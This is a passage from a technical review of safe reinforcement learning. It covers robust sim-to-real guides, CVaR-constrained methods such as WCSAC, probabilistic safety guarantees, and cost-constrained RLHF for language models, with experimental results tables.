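The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a goal and avoid hazards. The easiest task had one fixed hazard, the next had four hazards and four fragile vases, and the hardest had eight hazards and a vase in new positions each episode. Over 10 runs per method, only control-switch and a competing method, EGPO, kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. EGPO had the advantage of an expert already trained on the real task. Two standard methods that learned from scratch exceeded the limit early on and never became safe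 in the hardest task. Pretraining them on the exploration bonus did not make them safe.

Linear decay did not keep the mixture safe, so the method's safety depends on the mixing rule. In further tests, only one of the two agents collected data. Training was safe when the guide collected the data, but the student did not learn a safe optimal policy. The student ended up safe when it collected the data itself, but it violated the cost limit early in training.

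### When the real environment behaves differently

The third assumption fails if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, allow such differences. They assume the real dynamics come from an unknown but bounded set, and that a suitable mapping between the states still exists. By their theorem, there is then some radius such that a guide that is safe in the practice environment under all dynamics within that radius is also safe under all possible real dynamics. As before, the actions must match and the practice limit must not be higher than the real one.

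In the proof, the radius is the largest distance between the practice dynamics and any of the possible real ones, after the mapping has translated them. An engineer who does not know the real dynamics cannot calculate this distance, so the theorem justifies making the guide more robust but does not show how much robustness is enough. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no safe policy if the radius is large.

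To train robust guides, the researchers added random noise to the guide's actions, let an adversary disturb the actions to raise the cost, or rewarded the guide for acting more randomly. A weight α sets the strength of the disturbance. The researchers could prove what radius a given α provides only in special cases, so they measured the effect. They varied the robot's mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values, in 64 combinations. For guides trained with random noise, the table shows the expected cost in the worst of these combinations.

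| Practice task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise α = 0.12 | Noise α = 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hazard | 5 | 805 | 874 | 3 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 | 843 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537 | 90 | 859 |

Noise helped greatly in some cases and hurt in others. Only one of the worst cases in the table is clearly within its limit. Each entry comes from a single batch of guides, and Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about which α is best.

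They then trained students in the five-hazard task with a heavier robot and a more slippery floor, the combination that looked hardest. The student whose guide was trained at α = 0.29 had costs close to safe from the first episodes and did better than one with an ordinary guide. But a guide that was robust in practice did not always help. One that kept costs low in the one-hazard task gave its student an exceptionally poor start under the worst real dynamics.

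Another way to use practice is to choose the order of the tasks. Cevahir Koprulu, Simão, Jansen and Ufuk Topcu presented a method for this at ICLR 2025 in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with tasks in which the agent causes few violations, even if they offer little reward, and then moves on to others. In their experiments, the agent reached optimal performance with fewer violations than under any other method compared, though not necessarily with none.

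### Two guarantees from 2026

Recent work outside Simão's group reduces the need for an exact safety model. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the strong guarantees for tabular problems do not scale well to continuous ones. Their algorithm, SBSRL, starts from an approximate model whose error has a known bound. It draws many possible versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if its cost stays below a slightly lowered limit in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is very probably close to the true dynamics.

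They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes the error bound, Gaussian noise, and at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, for all dynamics the initial model allows. An expert must therefore supply a trustworthy bound on the error instead of exact probabilities.

With an error bound of 1 and a 5% chance of failure, Vignola and colleagues' formula requires at least 12 versions for a three-dimensional state and about 18 billion for 45 dimensions. They report that far fewer suffice in practice. They kept two simulated control tasks safe in every episode, and trained a real remote-controlled race car with 45-dimensional observations without exceeding its cost limit in three runs. The theorem does not apply to the car, because it used a small group of neural networks and started from recorded driving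 data.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) instead assumes that a safe policy is already running in the real system. Its method, Dejavu, trains candidate policies in a simulator and tests each one on data from the running policy before deploying it. Dejavu estimates a candidate's cost by reweighting the recorded episodes, a technique also used in the 2015 work on policy improvement by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh. It replaces the running policy only if an upper bound on the candidate's cost is within the limit.

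The guarantee covers an unlimited number of replacements. Dejavu bounds the combined failure probability of successive tests by giving later tests shrinking shares of a fixed total. When a test succeeds, Dejavu passes its share on to later tests. In the experiments, the probability that any deployed policy would ever exceed the cost limit was at most 10%, including a 2.5% allowance for an unsafe first policy.

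Unlike the guarantee from robust transfer, this one does not depend on the simulator's accuracy. A poor simulator only means candidates need more real data to pass. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes robust methods as provably safe but hard to scale, and proposes training across many randomized simulators with a penalty on cost where the simulators disagree. In tests on three benchmarks with 20 runs each, Tangri and Calliess found both SPiDR and Dejavu safe, but Dejavu earned more reward. Two of the benchmarks came from CRAX, a software library that Simão co-authored.

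Dejavu requires independent episodes, unchanging real dynamics and a known maximum for the weights. The last condition is hard to meet because weights can grow very large. If a candidate makes each of the 100 actions in an episode 10% more likely than the running policy did, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Dejavu cuts off weights that exceed the maximum, and can then underestimate the cost. Candidates therefore have to stay close to the running policy. Tangri and Calliess say the method's main limitation is the amount of real data it requires.

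## Limiting the worst outcomes

AlwaysSafe limits the expected cost of every policy it uses, but the cost of a single episode can still be many times the limit. In 2021 and 2022, Qisong Yang, Simão, Simon Tindemans and Matthijs Spaan published two versions of a method that limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead.

### What CVaR measures

Let C be the total cost of an episode under a fixed policy, and let F⁻¹(u) be the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. The Conditional Value-at-Risk at level α is:

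CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

For 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, this is the average cost of the ten episodes with the highest cost. At α = 1 it is the average over all 100, and a smaller α gives a stricter test.

A policy with CVaR_α ≤ d also keeps its average cost within d, because the worst episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes do. Fewer than a fraction α of its episodes can exceed d, since otherwise every episode in the worst fraction would cost more than d, and so would their average. A limit on the average is much weaker. If costs are never negative, an average within d ensures only that CVaR_α is at most d/α, so with d = 25 the worst tenth of episodes may still average 250.

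CVaR also depends on how bad the worst episodes are. If a crowded lobby delayed the delivery robot by 500 seconds instead of 50, 5% of trips would still exceed the limit, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 would be ten times as high.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, motivate the measure with a two-step example. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, for no reward and no cost. The cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, so it satisfies a limit on the average. But it moves twice in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of episodes, and each of those costs 2. The worst half of episodes therefore all cost 2, and the policy fails at α = 0.5. It would pass at α = 0.9, because the worst 90% of episodes include some with a single move and average 1.9.

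Each violation exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so the 81% is less alarming than it sounds. Still, meeting the stricter test lowers the expected return in this example. An agent that always moves at the first step and moves at the second with probability 0.475 has a CVaR of exactly 1.95 at α = 0.5, but its expected return is 1.475 instead of 1.8.

### How WCSAC works

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC) builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous states and actions. In SAC, one neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. SAC also rewards the actor for some randomness, so that it keeps exploring. SAC-Lagrangian, which was used to train the guides in the work on safe exploration, adds a second critic that estimates the expected cost. In WCSAC, the second critic instead estimates the whole distribution of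 future costs.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores each transition with its reward and cost.
2. From a sample of stored transitions, the reward critic updates its estimate of future reward, much as in Q-learning.
3. The safety critic updates its estimate of the distribution of future costs.
4. The algorithm computes the CVaR of that distribution at the chosen α.
5. The actor shifts towards actions with a high value of estimated reward − κ × estimated CVaR, where κ is the safety weight.
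6. The safety weight κ rises if the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls if it is below.

The designer therefore sets α and d, and the algorithm looks for the penalty.

In the 2021 version, the safety critic assumes that future costs follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, so it needs only a mean and a variance. Both come from recursions. The expected cost from here is the immediate cost plus γ times the expected cost from the next step. The variance from here is γ² times the sum of two terms: the average variance from the next step, and the variation in expected cost between the possible next steps. CVaR then has a closed formula:

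CVaR_α = mean + φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α × standard deviation

φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor multiplying the standard deviation is 0.20 for α = 0.9, 0.80 for α = 0.5 and 1.75 for α = 0.1. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the worst tenth of episodes would average about 18.8.

The limit that the algorithm enforces differs from a CVaR limit on whole episodes. The critic estimates discounted costs, so the algorithm converts the episode limit to a discounted one. For γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that cost builds up evenly over the episode, which Yang and colleagues admit is not strictly correct. The algorithm also adjusts the safety weight according to the average estimated CVaR across many stored situations, so low estimates in some can offset high ones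 in others.

### When the bell curve misses the tail

The Gaussian formula can badly underestimate rare, large costs. The coin-flipping delivery robot has a mean cost of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 10.8. At α = 0.05, the formula gives 3 + 2.06 × 10.8 = 25.3 seconds, but the true CVaR is 50. A designer who relied on the formula and set a limit of 30 seconds would accept this policy. The formula can also overestimate CVaR. At α = 0.5, it gives 11.6 seconds for the same robot, about twice the true 5.9.

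The journal version, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), therefore adds a critic that assumes no particular shape for the cost distribution. This critic, an implicit quantile network, takes a fraction τ as an extra input and estimates the cost that future episodes stay below with probability τ. Training weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For τ = 0.9, a cost above the estimate raises it nine times as much as a cost equally far below lowers it, so the estimate settles roughly where one cost in ten lies above it. To estimate the CVaR at level α, the algorithm draws several values of τ between 1 − α and 1 and averages the network's outputs.

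A toy problem about spies shows the difference between the Gaussian and quantile critics. On each mission, a spy chooses how much risk to take, gains information as reward and leaves traces as cost. In one variant, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian, and both critics kept the CVaR within the limit. In the other, spies who have learned too little after five missions retire early, which splits the total costs into two clusters. The quantile critic met the limit at every α tested, while the Gaussian critic met it only for α of 0.7 or more and became less safe as α decreased further.

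### What the tests found

The 2021 experiments used a simulated robot that had to reach a fixed goal near one fixed hazard. Each step inside the hazard had a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times and ran each resulting policy 100 times, for a total of 300 episodes per method.

| Method | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
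| SAC, no cost limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within the limit, but the worst 30 of its 300 episodes accounted for 99% of the total cost. Those 30 episodes had a higher cost than the worst tenth from the agent with no limit. Only WCSAC at α = 0.1 brought the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it had the lowest return in the table.

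The choice of α does not explain all of this. At α = 0.9, WCSAC has almost the same objective as SAC-Lagrangian, yet it had a lower cost and a higher return. Each method had three training runs, so one bad run could account for much of SAC-Lagrangian's tail.

The journal version provides stronger evidence, with 10 training runs and 1,000 test episodes per method. PointGoal has several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car-like robot must press the right button while avoiding hazards, moving objects and the wrong buttons. The limit was 25 in both tasks.

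| Method | PointGoal return | PointGoal mean cost | PointGoal CVaR, α = 0.5 | CarButton return | CarButton mean cost | CarButton CVaR, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, no cost limit | 28.9 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 21.4 | 201.1 | 247.1 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian critic, α = 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile critic, α = 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
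| Quantile critic, α = 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Only the quantile critic at α = 0.5 kept the worst half of episodes within the limit. However, on PointGoal, moving the limit from the mean to the worst half cut its return from 15.5 to 9.2. On CarButton, neither quantile agent completed much of the task.

The shape of the distribution cannot be the only reason the Gaussian critic failed. At α = 1 the formula reduces to the mean and does not use the bell curve, but the agent still averaged 40.4 on PointGoal. Yang and colleagues observed that the Gaussian agents' safety weight soon settled at a small value. It appears that the critic's estimate fell below the limit while the real costs did not, so the algorithm stopped improving safety.

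Some versions of WCSAC met its CVaR limit in some tests, but no theorem guarantees that a trained agent will meet it. Yang and colleagues write that they cannot ensure a safe training process and have no proof of convergence. AlwaysSafe has a proof that covers all of training, but only for the expected cost.

### Real costs instead of estimated ones

An agent can set its safety weight without relying on its critic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained agents that see only camera images and must infer much of the state from past observations. When the researchers set the weight from the critic's estimates, as WCSAC does, the estimates were too biased for the agents to learn safe policies, so they used the actual cost of each training episode instead. The resulting agent, Safe SLAC, ended up within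 a cost limit of 25 in five of six simulated tasks, and in the sixth after the researchers tripled the rate at which the weight changes. The limit applies to the expected cost, and Hogewind and colleagues leave a critic that estimates the whole cost distribution to future work.

Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*, studied an automated car merging into traffic. A reward function hand-tuned for one kind of traffic did not necessarily produce the best behavior when other drivers became more or less cooperative. Methods with a separate cost limit stayed safe and efficient without retuning.

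Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, make the same criticism of WCSAC, that the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail early in training. Their algorithm, SL-SAC, keeps a quantile critic for choosing actions but sets the safety weight from the CVaR of recent real episodes. In ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, SL-SAC kept the mean cost within the limit in all ten and WCSAC in nine. SL-SAC also earned more reward than WCSAC in nine tasks. Because these results measure mean cost, they give little evidence of how well either method controls the tail.

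Keswani and colleagues also prove that the error in a CVaR estimate is at most e/√α, where e is the root-mean-square error of the estimated quantiles. For e = 5 and α = 0.1, this is 15.8, so an agent with an estimated CVaR of 25 could have a true CVaR of almost 41. For a given e, the bound grows as α shrinks, which is why stricter levels are harder to verify. The bound alone cannot certify an agent, because calculating e requires the true cost distribution.

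Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Safety Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, extend the approach to several agents with a joint CVaR limit. They report proofs that their method satisfies the constraints and converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy within the constraints. Nobody has proved either property for the original WCSAC.

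### Tasks where no method controlled the tail

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the most skeptical assessment in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They call a policy tail-safe if the worst tenth of its episodes has an average cost of no more than 25. On running tasks with four simulated bodies, where the cost counts steps above a speed limit, several methods produced tail-safe policies. WCSAC did so for HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for Walker2d or Hopper.

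No method passed on PointGoal, where the agent navigates among many hazards. Tetteh and Fleming tried four ways of strengthening the constraint, including a quantile critic combined with a safety weight based on real episodes. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. The 22.6 that Yang and colleagues measured on PointGoal was for the worst half of episodes, so the results do not conflict, but they suggest that success at α = 0.5 may not carry over to α = 0.1.

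Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control the tail only if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all 200 test episodes of their agent were safe, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, a button-pressing task, some safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. They describe this as an association, not a cause, because every task where some method succeeded involved running and every task where all methods failed involved navigation. Simpler methods also worked on the running tasks. In single training runs, giving a standard method a stricter limit on the mean was enough to make the tail safe.

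### Cost limits for language models

Researchers have applied the same kind of constraint to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score well on it. The prompt is the starting state, and writing one response is an episode.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model assigns positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but limited only the average cost, using an adaptive penalty like SAC-Lagrangian's. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful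 responses on their evaluation prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

A limit on the average cost is weaker for language models than for robot navigation because a response can have a negative cost. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which satisfies the limit, but their CVaR at α = 0.1 is 8. Xiyue Peng and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" and propose a constraint for every prompt instead. Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), reduce rare toxic outputs by applying CVaR to the reward rather than to a separate cost.

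In 2025, Yaswanth Chittepu, Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced HC-RLHF, a method for limiting a model's expected cost with high confidence. Thomas had worked on safe policy improvement ten years earlier. HC-RLHF trains a model against a cost limit stricter than the actual one, then tests it and returns it only if an upper confidence bound on its expected cost is within the actual limit. They prove that the probability of returning an unsafe model is at most a value the user chooses, and they applied the method to three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A model counts as unsafe if its average score from the cost model exceeds the limit, so single responses can still be harmful even when the model passes.

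None of these papers comes from Simão's group. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF, like WCSAC, maximize reward under a separate cost limit, but that idea is decades older than all three.

Every limit of this kind, whether on the mean or the tail, protects only against harms that the cost signal records. The delivery robot's cost counts seconds spent close to people, so a robot that parks in front of a fire exit has zero cost and zero CVaR at every α. For a language model, the cost signal is a learned estimate of human judgments. If the raters did not notice that a confident medical answer was wrong, the cost model may score such answers as harmless. Training can then make them more common while the measured cost stays within its limit.
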